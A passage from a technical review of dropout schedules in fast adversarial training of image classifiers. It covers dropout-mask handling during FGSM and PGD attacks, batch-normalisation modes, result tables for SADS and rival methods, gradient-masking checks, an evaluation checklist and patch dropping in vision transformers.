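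The argument for a fixed mask also does not show that changing masks weakens an attack on the full network. In the two-unit example at p = 0.5, ten PGD steps of ε/4 with a new mask each time would move the pixel up by 0.625ε on average, ignoring clipping. Some steps cancel each other, but the attack still tends towards the perturbation that works on the average network. Changing the mask is therefore probably less harmful in PGD than in FGSM, which takes only one step.

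*DropAttack* (Ni, Li and Kao, 2021) perturbs both the inputs and the weights, and applies a random mask to the perturbation rather than to the network's units. Each entry is attacked with probability p, so p = 0.7 leaves 30% of entries unperturbed. Like FreeLB, and for much the same reason, the multi-step version keeps the mask fixed after the first step. The paper does not compare this with changing the mask at each step, but extra steps made little difference, with clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 86.09% for one step and 86.07% for three.

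The same researchers later used different masks deliberately in *R-AT* (Ni, Li and Kao, 2022), passing each adversarial example through the network twice and penalising differences between the two outputs. For one recurrent network, average accuracy on four text datasets was 71.31% with standard adversarial training, 71.60% with two passes and no penalty, and 72.95% with the penalty. Most of the gain came from making the thinned networks agree, which neither SADS nor FreeLB does explicitly.

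### What SADS leaves unspecified

The SADS algorithm generates FGSM examples "using the current state of the network" and does not mention dropout masks. Kurakin and colleagues used almost the same phrase in their 2016 algorithm, so the wording is not evidence of a particular choice. The SADS paper also has no link to code that would show which masks were used. Vivek and Babu probably left the network in training mode both to generate the examples and to train on them, since this is the simplest implementation, and that would give different masks. Anyone reproducing their results should try both different masks and a shared one.

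Kilian Batzner compared FGSM training on MNIST with and without reusing the dropout mask in an informal 2018 experiment, which *Should Dropout masks be reused during Adversarial Training?* (2019) reproduces. Reusing the mask made little difference to clean accuracy but seemed to improve accuracy on adversarial test images. Batzner plots the results but doesn't give numbers in the text.

Batzner's code (2018) is a very limited test of what matters for SADS. It trains a network with three convolutional layers and a single dropout layer (p = 0.5) just before the output, uses one fixed random seed, and tests the network only with FGSM. Higher FGSM accuracy can be a symptom of catastrophic overfitting, so the experiment needs repeating with PGD. It also needs repeating with dropout after every non-linear layer.

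### The effect on the loss ratio

Mask handling can change R_ε, the ratio of adversarial to clean loss, even when the network's robustness stays the same. In the two-unit example with ε = 0.1, an average clean loss of 0.1 and p = 0.5, R_ε would be 1.6 with a shared mask, 1.2 with no dropout during the attack and 1.05 with different masks. As the dropout rate falls to zero, all three approach 1.2.

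With a shared mask, R_ε could therefore fall during SADS just because dropout is ending. With different masks, R_ε could be close to 1 early in training even though FGSM still works well against the full network. These are predictions from a linear example, and Vivek and Babu do not state whether dropout was active when they measured R_ε.

For monitoring, it is safer to turn dropout off, then compute a separate FGSM perturbation and measure both losses. This takes some extra computation only on the batches where R_ε is measured.

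### Batch normalisation during the attack

The attack can also run batch normalisation in training mode, which uses batch statistics and updates the stored averages, or in evaluation mode, which uses the stored averages and leaves them unchanged. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the two modes during the attack, keeping training mode for the weight update. The table shows the change from using evaluation mode, in percentage points on CIFAR-10:

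| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, six architectures | +0.89 to +1.91 | −0.56 to +0.06 | −0.34 to +0.24 |
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | +1.44 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| FGSM from a random start, WideResNet-34-10 | +1.07 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Evaluation mode improved clean accuracy by about a point and made little difference to robustness. Pang and colleagues recommend it because a multi-step attack in training mode adds the statistics of every intermediate image to batch normalization's stored averages. This problem is smaller with FGSM, which makes only one extra pass. In SADS, that pass would add clean images to averages that otherwise come entirely from FGSM examples.

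None of these comparisons varied dropout, but in PyTorch, calling `eval()` on the whole network changes the batch normalisation mode and also switches off dropout. Someone who follows the advice of Pang and colleagues this way also turns off dropout for the attack, perhaps without noticing.

Early in SADS, that combination also exposes the attack to the mismatch between dropout and the stored variances. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that, even without dropout, batch and stored variances did not fully converge on some channels during adversarial training. It addressed this by training with the stored statistics for the last ten epochs.

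Setting each layer's mode separately avoids the larger mismatch. A reasonable default is to use a shared dropout mask and keep batch normalisation in evaluation mode during the attack. For an attack without dropout, it may be better to use batch statistics and restore the stored averages afterwards.

### One training step

The pseudocode below follows SADS but passes the dropout mask to the network as an explicit input. The masks include the usual rescaling, and each image gets its own randomly drawn masks.

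```
TRAIN_STEP(x, y, t, choice):
    p = max(0, P_d * (1 - t / (r_d * T)))
    update_mask = draw a mask for every dropout layer at rate p

    if choice == "same":   attack_mask = update_mask
    if choice == "new":    attack_mask = draw another mask at rate p
    if choice == "none":   attack_mask = all ones

    # Attack: the weights stay fixed
    batch normalisation: use stored averages, do not update them
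    g = gradient of L(network(x, attack_mask), y) with respect to x
    x_adv = clip(x + eps * sign(g), 0, 1)
    treat x_adv as a constant

    # Weight update
    batch normalisation: use batch statistics, update stored averages
    clear all weight gradients
    loss = L(network(x_adv, update_mask), y)
    compute weight gradients and update the weights
```

For PGD, the attack repeats the gradient step with the same `attack_mask` and clips the perturbation to the budget each time.

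Standard dropout layers do not accept a mask as input, so Batzner's code uses a custom layer that applies dropout to an array of ones, stores the result and multiplies later inputs by it. The stored mask therefore already includes the rescaling. A post on PyTorch's forum, *How to implement reusable dropout for freeLB in pytorch?*, suggests resetting the random seed before each pass instead. This works only if both passes draw the same random numbers in the same order, and every batch needs a new seed.

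### Implementation errors

Many mistakes in mask handling produce no error message, and training continues with a different method from the one intended.

| Error | Symptom |
|---|---|
| The network stays in evaluation mode after the attack | Changing P_d has no effect, and the stored averages never change |
| The masks differ when they should match | Two passes over the same batch give different losses before any weight update |
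| Every batch uses the same seed | The same units are missing in every batch while p is constant, and accuracy changes sharply when dropout is switched off |
| The code draws a random starting point between setting the seed and running the network | The masks differ even though the seed is the same |
| The software expects the probability of keeping a unit | Dropout increases as the schedule falls, and accuracy drops towards chance |
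| Weight gradients from the attack remain when the update begins | The update includes the clean loss, so the weight gradients change if the programmer clears them first |
| Batch normalisation updates its averages during a PGD attack | Clean accuracy is about a point lower than it could be |
| R_ε compares an adversarial loss with dropout on and a clean loss with dropout off | R_ε differs from 1 even when ε is zero |

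The keep-probability error is easy to miss with the CIFAR-10 settings because an initial value of 0.5 gives the same dropout rate under both conventions. Printing the fraction of zeros in a mask at the start of training and again a few epochs later reveals the error. Another test is to set ε to zero. R_ε should then equal 1, apart from rounding, if both losses use the same mask and batch normalisation mode.

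## Testing the trained model and counting the cost

A correct implementation can still produce a network that resists only weak attacks. Vivek and Babu tested SADS with several attacks on three datasets. SADS was much faster than multi-step PGD training but clearly less robust on two of the datasets, although they concluded that it performs "on par" with multi-step training.

### Accuracy on three datasets

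Vivek and Babu used LeNet+ for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10. They first ran white-box attacks, which use the gradients of the network under attack. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. PGD took 40 steps of 0.01 on the first two datasets and seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Iterative FGSM took as many steps as PGD, but it started from the clean image and its steps added up to exactly the perturbation budget.

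| Dataset | Attack | Normal training | FGSM training | SADS | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 99.24 | 99.34 | 98.89 ± 0.01 | 98.41 | 98.70 |
| | FGSM | 11.65 | 89.04 | 94.78 ± 0.19 | 95.56 | 96.30 |
| | Iterative FGSM | 0.31 | 1.19 | 89.35 ± 0.09 | 92.64 | 95.14 |
| | PGD | 0.01 | 0.17 | 88.51 ± 0.22 | 92.08 | 95.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 91.42 | 90.45 | 85.21 ± 0.08 | 84.55 | 86.69 |
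| | FGSM | 6.46 | 83.43 | 75.81 ± 1.31 | 77.30 | 80.39 |
| | Iterative FGSM | 1.01 | 21.26 | 71.14 ± 1.01 | 75.95 | 78.94 |
| | PGD | 0.16 | 16.65 | 69.51 ± 1.43 | 75.18 | 78.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.75 | 94.04 | 82.01 ± 0.06 | 85.70 | 87.20 |
| | FGSM | 28.16 | 98.54 | 51.99 ± 1.02 | 53.96 | 56.34 |
| | Iterative FGSM | 0.07 | 0.31 | 46.37 ± 1.17 | 48.65 | 51.21 |
| | PGD | 0.03 | 0.09 | 45.66 ± 1.26 | 47.23 | 50.03 |

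All figures are percentages. The SADS figures are averages over three runs, shown with standard deviations. The paper gives no standard deviations for the other methods.

The improvement over plain FGSM training is far too large to be chance, but it may not all come from dropout. Vivek and Babu explain in their supplement that their FGSM baseline replaced only part of each batch with adversarial images, while SADS replaces the whole batch. This probably accounts for some of the 12-point difference in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it is unlikely to explain the difference in robustness, because FGSM training also collapsed to 0% when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained only on adversarial images.

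Whether SADS is "on par" with PGD training depends on the dataset. On MNIST, SADS misclassified 11.5% of PGD images, about 45% more than the 7.9% misclassified after PGD training. This gap of 3.6 points is 16 times the standard deviation of the SADS runs. On Fashion-MNIST, SADS was 5.7 points less robust, a gap four times the standard deviation. Its gain in clean accuracy was much smaller, about half a point on both datasets.

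On CIFAR-10, SADS's robust accuracy was only 1.6 points lower than that of PGD training. If PGD training varies as much between runs as SADS does, the standard error of this difference is about 1.5 points. The two methods could therefore be equally robust, but SADS could also be four points worse. Its clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower, well outside the variation between runs. Methods that lose clean accuracy often gain robustness, but SADS scored lower on both.

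TRADES beat SADS by 6.5, 8.5 and 4.4 points under PGD on the three datasets, so "on par" is inaccurate for that comparison.

### Transferred attacks

Vivek and Babu also tested the networks against black-box attacks, which need no access to the target's weights. They made the adversarial images with separate, normally trained networks: VGG-11 and DenseNet-BC-100 for CIFAR-10, and two small convolutional networks for the other datasets. The attacks were FGSM and a momentum version of iterative FGSM, which tends to transfer well to other networks.

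SADS came within 1.3 points of PGD training in all 12 comparisons. This is consistent with "on par", but it cannot establish that SADS is robust, because a network that fails under PGD can also score well on this test. Plain FGSM training beat PGD training in seven of the eight comparisons on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, including by 86.9% to 80.3% on FGSM images from DenseNet, yet a network trained this way had 0.09% accuracy under PGD.

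The transferred images were probably too easy. They lowered the SADS network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only two to four points, so the ranking mostly followed clean accuracy. The MNIST test was more informative, because networks trained with plain FGSM scored 71% to 79%, while those trained with SADS or PGD scored about 95% or more.

The choice of attack can change which training method looks more robust. On CIFAR-10, the three versions of ensemble adversarial training had about 93% clean accuracy and 60% to 63% accuracy under FGSM, while SADS had 82% and 52%. Vivek and Babu found SADS more accurate only when they tested with PGD.

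### Distance to the nearest error

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, with no fixed limit on its size. The size is measured by the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A more robust network should require a larger perturbation.

| Attack | Dataset | FGSM training | SADS | PGD training | SADS relative to PGD training |
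|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | MNIST | 1.455 | 3.692 | 4.633 | 80% |
| DeepFool | Fashion-MNIST | 1.514 | 2.305 | 2.635 | 87% |
| DeepFool | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.22 | 80% |
| Carlini–Wagner | MNIST | 0.798 | 2.321 | 2.779 | 84% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Fashion-MNIST | 1.167 | 1.308 | 1.572 | 83% |
| Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 81% |

The Carlini–Wagner figures are easier to compare than the DeepFool figures, because the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on at least 99% of images in every case. DeepFool's success rate on MNIST was 96% against SADS but 86% against PGD training.

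On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a perturbation seven times as large for SADS as for plain FGSM training, but 19% smaller than for PGD training. The standard deviation for SADS was only 0.014, so this 19% deficit is much clearer than the 1.6-point deficit under the PGD attack. However, SADS and PGD training both used perturbations with a limit on each pixel, so ℓ₂ distance is not quite what they were designed to improve.

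### Training and testing time

Vivek and Babu timed the methods on one Nvidia Titan Xp graphics card. The table adds the total for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | MNIST, seconds per epoch | CIFAR-10, seconds per epoch | Relative to normal training on CIFAR-10 | 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.7 | 104 | 1.0 | 2.9 hours |
| FGSM | 4.1 | 159 | 1.5 | 4.4 hours |
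| SADS | 4.3 | 187 | 1.8 | 5.2 hours |
| PGD | 53 | 820 | 7.9 | 22.8 hours |
| TRADES | 104 | 1,558 | 15.0 | 43.3 hours |

SADS was 4.4 times as fast as PGD training on CIFAR-10 and 12 times as fast on MNIST, where PGD took 40 steps.

SADS took 28 seconds (18%) longer than plain FGSM training, and most of the extra time seems to come from attacking more images rather than from dropout. In *Plug-And-Pipeline*, Vivek, Revanur and colleagues estimate that attacking n of the m images in a batch multiplies normal training time by 1 + n/m. Plain FGSM training took 1.5 times as long as normal training, so it probably attacked about half of each batch. Normal training took 104 seconds, so attacking every image should take about 208 seconds, compared with the 187 seconds measured for SADS.

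The same rule predicts 832 seconds for seven-step PGD training, close to the measured 820. The rule is less accurate for *Improving the Affordability of Robustness Training for DNNs* (Gupta, 2020), which trained the same architecture in 2.2 hours normally and 14.7 hours with ten-step PGD. PGD training took 6.7 times as long, while the rule predicts 11 times. Timings from different machines or codebases are therefore hard to compare.

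Tuning can erase the time SADS saves over PGD training. Five SADS runs take 26 hours on CIFAR-10, longer than one PGD run, and a search over twelve combinations of settings and seeds would take 62 hours. PGD training also has settings to tune, but it does not need a dropout schedule. SADS saves the most time when someone already has working settings and needs to train many similar networks.

Faster hardware and smaller networks also reduce the absolute time saved. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs in 33 minutes with FGSM and 1.9 hours with PGD.

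Thorough testing can take as much computation as single-step training. AutoAttack runs up to 1,900 gradient iterations per image across its three gradient-based attacks, plus up to 5,000 queries in Square Attack. Testing 10,000 images therefore takes at most 19 million gradient iterations, while FGSM training for 100 epochs on 50,000 images takes 10 million gradient computations. Testing takes considerably less computation when it skips images that an earlier attack has broken.

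### Tests for gradient masking

High accuracy under PGD could mean that a network is robust, or that its gradients are a poor guide for finding adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. To distinguish the two, Vivek and Babu ran four sanity tests from published guidelines and also increased the number of PGD steps. SADS passed all of them, but each test rules out only certain kinds of masking.

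| Test | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative attacks succeed more often than FGSM | Gradients so misleading that extra steps make the attack worse | Low robustness, since a collapsed FGSM-trained network also passes |
| White-box attacks succeed more often than transferred ones | A network whose own gradients are less useful than those of another network | Weaknesses that neither attack finds |
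| Accuracy falls to zero at a very large budget | An attack that cannot find errors that certainly exist | Missed errors at the budget of interest |
| Accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows | Large perturbations that do less harm than small ones | Masking that weakens the attack at every budget |
| Accuracy levels off as PGD takes more steps | An attack that stopped too early | An attack that is stuck however long it runs |

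The first test, whether PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM does, doesn't distinguish SADS from plain FGSM training, which also passes it on CIFAR-10 with 98.54% accuracy under FGSM and 0.09% under PGD. The two methods differ in their accuracy under PGD.

The result of the second test depends on the white-box attack used. On Fashion-MNIST, white-box FGSM reduced the FGSM-trained network's accuracy to 83.4%, while the transferred attacks left it at 85% to 88%. The network therefore passed the test with FGSM, even though PGD reduced its accuracy to 16.7%.

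A flat accuracy curve under more PGD steps can also be misleading, because extra steps don't strengthen the attack if the gradient of the cross-entropy loss has vanished. One CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested had 89.48% accuracy under 100 iterations of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Its accuracy was 0% with the other Auto-PGD loss in AutoAttack, which avoids this problem. Croce and Hein also found that researchers who tried to follow the guidelines behind these sanity tests could still evaluate their defences poorly.

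The Carlini–Wagner results are better evidence that SADS does not just mask its gradients, because that attack does not rely on the usual cross-entropy loss. It fooled the FGSM-trained network on CIFAR-10 with very small perturbations, but the SADS-trained network required perturbations closer in size to those for PGD training. If SADS severely masked the usual loss, the difference between SADS and PGD training on this test would probably have been much larger.

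Vivek and Babu did not try an attack that queries the network without using gradients, which matters most for MNIST. Square Attack, an attack of this type, did at least as well as each gradient-based attack in AutoAttack on all nine MNIST models in Croce and Hein's main evaluation. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained model to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for Auto-PGD. SADS's 88.51% accuracy under PGD on MNIST therefore probably overestimates its robustness.

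### The missing AutoAttack result

The SADS paper has no AutoAttack result, which is understandable because AutoAttack appeared the same year. Croce and Hein's main evaluation does not include SADS either.

AutoAttack results for similar models give a rough idea of how much robust accuracy SADS might lose. Mądry and colleagues reported 47.04% for their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, and AutoAttack lowered it to 44.04%. Wong and colleagues reported 46.06% for FGSM from a random start, which fell to 43.21%. If SADS also lost about three points, it would have about 43%. The loss could be larger, since its starting figure of 45.66% comes from only seven PGD steps. Several other defences in the evaluation lost more than 20 points.

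In the more recent *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) developed a single-step method that changes the shape of the perturbation when the input gradient is concentrated in a few pixels. Using WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, as in the SADS experiment, they report 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a gap of almost nine percentage points.

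The attacks alone may not explain the nine-point difference. Clean accuracy is 81.67% in the PGD-50 results and 79.81% in the AutoAttack results, so the networks appear to come from different training runs. For FGSM from a random start, accuracy is 0% under PGD-50 but 35.77% under AutoAttack, which would make little sense for the same networks. In another experiment, Mehouachi and Jabari ran both attacks on the same ResNet-18 networks, trained with an extended version of their method. Accuracy was 56.12% under PGD-50 and 49.62% under AutoAttack, a gap of 6.5 points.

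Pan and Yao measured CIFAR-10 accuracy under both PGD-50 and AutoAttack, and most of the gaps between the two were two to six points, but PGD-50 can miss a failure almost completely. ELLE, a method that encourages local linearity, averaged 47.19% accuracy under PGD-50, with a standard deviation of 8.82 points, and 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. The most likely explanation is that two of its three runs succeeded and the third failed, with about 37% accuracy under PGD-50 and only about 3% under AutoAttack.

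A gap of this kind would change the assessment of SADS, which trails PGD training by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 under a weak attack. If AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of SADS by even three points more than that of PGD training, the two methods would no longer look similar.

### Larger budgets and underfitting

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli offered no test results with their objections that SADS might fail at larger budgets or make a network underfit.

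The lack of tests at larger budgets is a serious gap because single-step methods can fail just above a budget at which they work. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM from a random start worked on CIFAR-10 up to 9/255 but had 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found a limit of 8/255 when training for 200 epochs. Early stopping avoids total failure, but at 16/255 random-start FGSM with early stopping had 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

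Vivek and Babu attacked their networks with larger perturbations as one of the sanity tests, but they had trained those networks at the standard perturbation budgets. Finding out whether SADS prevents a collapse when the perturbation budget in training is larger requires new training runs.

Mehouachi and Jabari provide some indirect evidence. They used a fixed dropout rate of 0.1 in their main comparison, and FGSM from a random start still collapsed on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and at every larger budget they tried. A low dropout rate therefore does not reliably prevent collapse. This result is weaker evidence about SADS, which starts at a rate of 0.5 on the same dataset.

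The evidence on underfitting is mixed. On CIFAR-10, SADS was less accurate than PGD training on clean images and under all three white-box attacks, as one would expect if it underfitted. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, its clean accuracy was slightly higher. Vivek and Babu do not report accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, which would help settle the question. If SADS fits those images as well as PGD training does, its lower test accuracy must have another cause.

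The datasets are also small, with ten classes each and images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. The failure may occur at a smaller budget on larger images. Mehouachi and Jabari report that FGSM training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet gave 25.86% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 0.08% at 6/255.

### Replication

SADS appears to have no published independent replication. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty fast training methods in one codebase, but dropout scheduling is not among them. An exact replication is harder because it is unclear how SADS handles dropout masks during the attack.

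Adding SADS to that codebase would probably be the easiest way to test it fairly. Mehouachi and Jabari added their own method this way, changing only the attack step in the benchmark's FGSM training. SADS would need dropout layers and a schedule, but the architecture, data, optimiser and attacks could stay the same. The benchmark also applies weight averaging and label smoothing to every method, so it would be worth running SADS without them too, in case they hide or duplicate the effect of dropout.

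### Dropout at test time

SADS uses dropout only in training, so the finished network always gives the same output for the same image. Some defences keep dropping units at test time, so the attacker cannot know which units will be active. Stochastic activation pruning, a defence from 2018, drops activations at random but is more likely to keep the large ones.

This randomness can make an attack look weaker than it is. In the earlier example of two hidden units with p = 0.5, raising the pixel does the most damage on average, but an attack that computes its gradient with a single mask raises it only half the time.

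The solution is to average the gradient over K independently drawn masks before each step:

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(\theta_{r_k},\,x,\,y)$$

In the example, the gradient has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.72 across masks, so averaging it over K masks gives a standard error of 0.72/√K. The attack moves the pixel in the right direction about 88% of the time with 20 masks and more than 99% of the time with 100. Athalye and colleagues used this kind of averaging against random defences and found that stochastic activation pruning depended on masked gradients.

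Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at every step when they test a random defence. They also make Square Attack accept a change only if it lowers the average score over 20 passes. They leave out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that the model can classify the input correctly again under a new mask. With these changes, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all nine evaluations of random defences, by more than ten points in seven of them. One model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

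*DDDM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines test-time dropout with a rule that collects predictions from different masks until one class is sufficiently probable. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 5.24% to 68.46% with dropout rates chosen for that attack, and to 36.76% with one pair of rates for all attacks. The lower figure is more relevant because a defender has to set the rates before knowing which attack will come. Chen and colleagues suggest that dropout helps by disturbing the loss surface, which makes attacks harder, but an attacker can average over masks to try to overcome this.

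If the evaluation code accidentally leaves dropout on while testing an early SADS checkpoint, the network's outputs become random. Clean accuracy then falls, and PGD may seem less effective than it is. Once the schedule has reduced the dropout rate to zero, dropout has no effect, but leaving the network in training mode still makes batch normalisation use the wrong statistics.

### An evaluation checklist

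1. Put the network in evaluation mode and classify the same images twice. The outputs should match. If the defence is meant to be random, average at least 20 gradients per attack step and report accuracy over several runs.
2. Choose the checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy on images held out from training. Pan and Yao use 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. Keep the test set for the final result.
3. Use all 10,000 test images. At 45% robust accuracy, the standard error is about 0.5 points with 10,000 images and 1.6 points with 1,000, which is as large as the gap between SADS and PGD training on CIFAR-10.
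4. Report clean, FGSM, PGD-50 and AutoAttack accuracy for the same checkpoint, with the budget, step size and number of restarts. For MNIST, also report Square Attack separately.
5. Plot PGD accuracy against the number of steps and the size of the budget. Treat a failure as proof of a problem, but don't treat a pass as proof of robustness.
6. Compare SADS with PGD training and with FGSM training that attacks the whole batch. Use the same architecture, number of epochs and learning-rate schedule, and include the best fixed dropout rate.
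7. Train every method with at least three seeds and report each run as well as the average, because an average can hide one collapsed network.
8. Retrain at 10/255, 12/255 and 16/255 to find where the method stops working.
9. Measure clean and robust accuracy on training images with dropout off. Low accuracy there points to underfitting.
10. Time all methods on the same hardware. Report peak memory and the total time for tuning as well as the time for one run.

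## Using dropout when training vision transformers

Vivek and Babu tested SADS only on convolutional networks. Vision transformers, now a common alternative, have no convolutional feature maps to drop, and they often fail for different reasons. Researchers have therefore tried dropping other things, including parts of the image, parts of the gradient and whole layers.

### Where dropout can act

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives 196 tokens. Most versions add a class token, which the network uses at the end to predict the label. The tokens then pass through a series of blocks, of which ViT-Base, a standard model, has 12. As Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) explain in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, each block has two steps:

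$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(x'))$$

Attention lets every token collect information from all the others through a weighted average. The MLP is a small fully connected network that processes each token separately. Each step adds its output to its input, as in a residual block.

| Method | What it removes | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
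| Patch dropping | Whole tokens | Forward pass |
| Attention dropout | Random values in the attention output | Forward pass |
| Stochastic depth, or drop path | Everything a randomly chosen layer adds | Forward pass |
| Attention random dropping | The gradient through some attention layers | Only while generating the attack |
| Perturbation random masking | The perturbation on some patches | Only while generating the attack |

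The SADS rule of placing dropout after every non-linear layer is ambiguous in vision transformers. The usual activation function appears only inside the MLP, so one reading leaves attention without dropout. But the softmax in attention is also non-linear, so another reading places dropout after it.

### Dropping patches in single-step training

In *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on ImageNet using FGSM from a random start. The perturbation budget was 2/255, and they tested the networks with 100-step PGD. Over three runs without dropping anything, training was very unstable, and robust accuracy sometimes fell to zero.

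Dropping random input patches made training more stable, and so did attention dropout. Wu and colleagues suggest that both work as regularisers. These results are some of the most direct evidence that dropout can limit catastrophic overfitting in transformers. However, both methods could lower the final robust accuracy.

They show the effect of several attention dropout rates only as training curves, but they give exact results for patch dropping. Removing a given share of the input patches saves about the same share of the computation, and they tested savings of 20%, 40% and 60%. The table shows accuracy under PGD-100 at 2/255:

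| Model and method | No dropping | 20% saved | 40% saved | 60% saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, random patches | 48.28 | 39.02 | 31.16 | 21.01 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention-guided | 48.28 | 48.15 | 48.46 | 46.60 |
| ViT-Base, random patches | 49.26 | 45.02 | 36.81 | 33.17 |
| ViT-Base, attention-guided | 49.26 | 49.80 | 50.02 | 48.20 |

Random dropping is clearly not worthwhile at these rates, especially for the small model. One reason may be that it weakens the attack. The gradient is zero for a dropped patch, so FGSM leaves that patch with only its random starting noise. If the weight update then drops a new random 40% of patches, about 40% of the patches it uses will carry only this noise. The paper does not specify whether the attack and the weight update drop the same patches.

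The attention-guided method, AGAT, removes the tokens that matter least to the others. Attention has several parallel parts called heads. If A_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j in one head, the score of token j is

$$a_j = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_i A_{ij}$$

where h is the number of heads. In each block, AGAT carries out the weighted average, ranks the tokens by this score and keeps the top 90%. It never drops the class token. The number of tokens shrinks from block to block, and the last of 12 blocks receives 0.9¹¹, or 31%, of them. Averaged over all the blocks, about 60% of the tokens remain, which explains the 40% saving in computation. For models with 36 blocks, Wu and colleagues drop only 3% per block to save roughly the same amount.

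This protects the attack in two ways. The dropped tokens mostly come from the background, and they have already passed some information to other tokens, so their pixels can still receive a gradient. The method also involves no random draw, which makes it closer to pruning than to dropout. The attack and the weight update therefore use mostly the same mask, although a perturbation can change the ranking slightly.

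AGAT cut the training time for ViT-Base from 86 hours to 56. Random dropping took 55 hours, so choosing which patches to drop added only about an hour. Across all nine transformers, AGAT's accuracy under PGD-100 at 2/255 ranged from 0.6 points below training without dropping to 2.5 points above it. Random dropping lowered accuracy for every model, but by only 1.7 points for CaiT-S36, which has 68 million weights.

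AGAT's time savings are convincing, but its small gains in robustness are not. In the main comparison, ViT-Base has 50.06% accuracy without dropping and 51.11% with AGAT. In the comparison of dropping rates, what appear to be the same settings give 49.26% and 50.02%. The difference between the two comparisons is about as large as the reported gain from AGAT. The baseline can also collapse in some runs and not in others, so a single run per setting is not enough to show that AGAT makes a network more robust.

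### Dropping patches only at first

Random patch dropping does much less damage if training ends on complete images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for 200 epochs on reduced images, then for 20 epochs on full images with a stronger attack. The table shows the results after both stages:

| Images in the first stage | First-stage computation | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
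|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 100% | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Half the patches dropped at random | 50% | 72.0% | 51.9% |
| Three quarters dropped at random | 25% | 67.3% | 46.5% |
| Three quarters dropped, keeping one large block | 25% | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels | 25% | 73.0% | 52.5% |

Dropping half the patches reduced robust accuracy by 2.6 points here, while Wu and colleagues lost more than 12 points with a saving of 40%. The two experiments used different attacks and training schedules, so the final stage may not account for the whole difference. But it clearly helped with the shrunken images, raising PGD-20 accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%.

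SADS similarly removes dropout well before training ends. For transformers, however, there is less reason to drop patches at all if the only aim is to save time. Given the same compute, shrinking the images worked better than either way of dropping patches, probably because shrinking keeps a coarse version of the whole image.

### Whether transformers collapse in single-step training

The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that transformers need protection from catastrophic overfitting, but other studies differ on how often it occurs. In *Blacksmith*, Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2023) found that every fast method they tried from the literature on convolutional networks collapsed on vision transformers. Even two-step PGD training sometimes failed.

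*SORA* reports the opposite for ViT-Small on CIFAR-10. After plain FGSM training, accuracy was 25.41% under FGSM and 25.39% under PGD-10, with no sign of catastrophic overfitting. On PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, the same architecture clearly did overfit catastrophically, with 82.40% accuracy under FGSM but only 8.15% under PGD-10.

Underfitting could explain the CIFAR-10 result. The FGSM-trained network classified only 38% of clean images correctly, so it may never have learned enough to overfit to the attack. *SORA* notes that Salmani and colleagues used pre-trained networks, which usually fit small datasets much better. Underfitting is only a hypothesis, and *SORA* attributes the result to transformers' smoother loss instead. Either way, a stable run with very low accuracy is poor evidence that a transformer does not need dropout.

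The remedy in *Blacksmith* also skips part of the network, but in a fixed pattern. For each batch, it randomly chooses either to train the whole network with ordinary FGSM or to update only roughly the first half of the blocks using a two-step PGD attack. It computes the PGD attack with the later blocks bypassed, which is possible because every block has the same input and output shape. Salmani and colleagues report robustness similar to two-step PGD training in about the time of FGSM training.

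Skipping parts of the network can also help convolutional networks. *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) samples subnetworks during single-step training. It reports that this prevents catastrophic overfitting and makes training 1.2 times as fast as FGSM with a random start.

### Dropping gradients and perturbations in multi-step training

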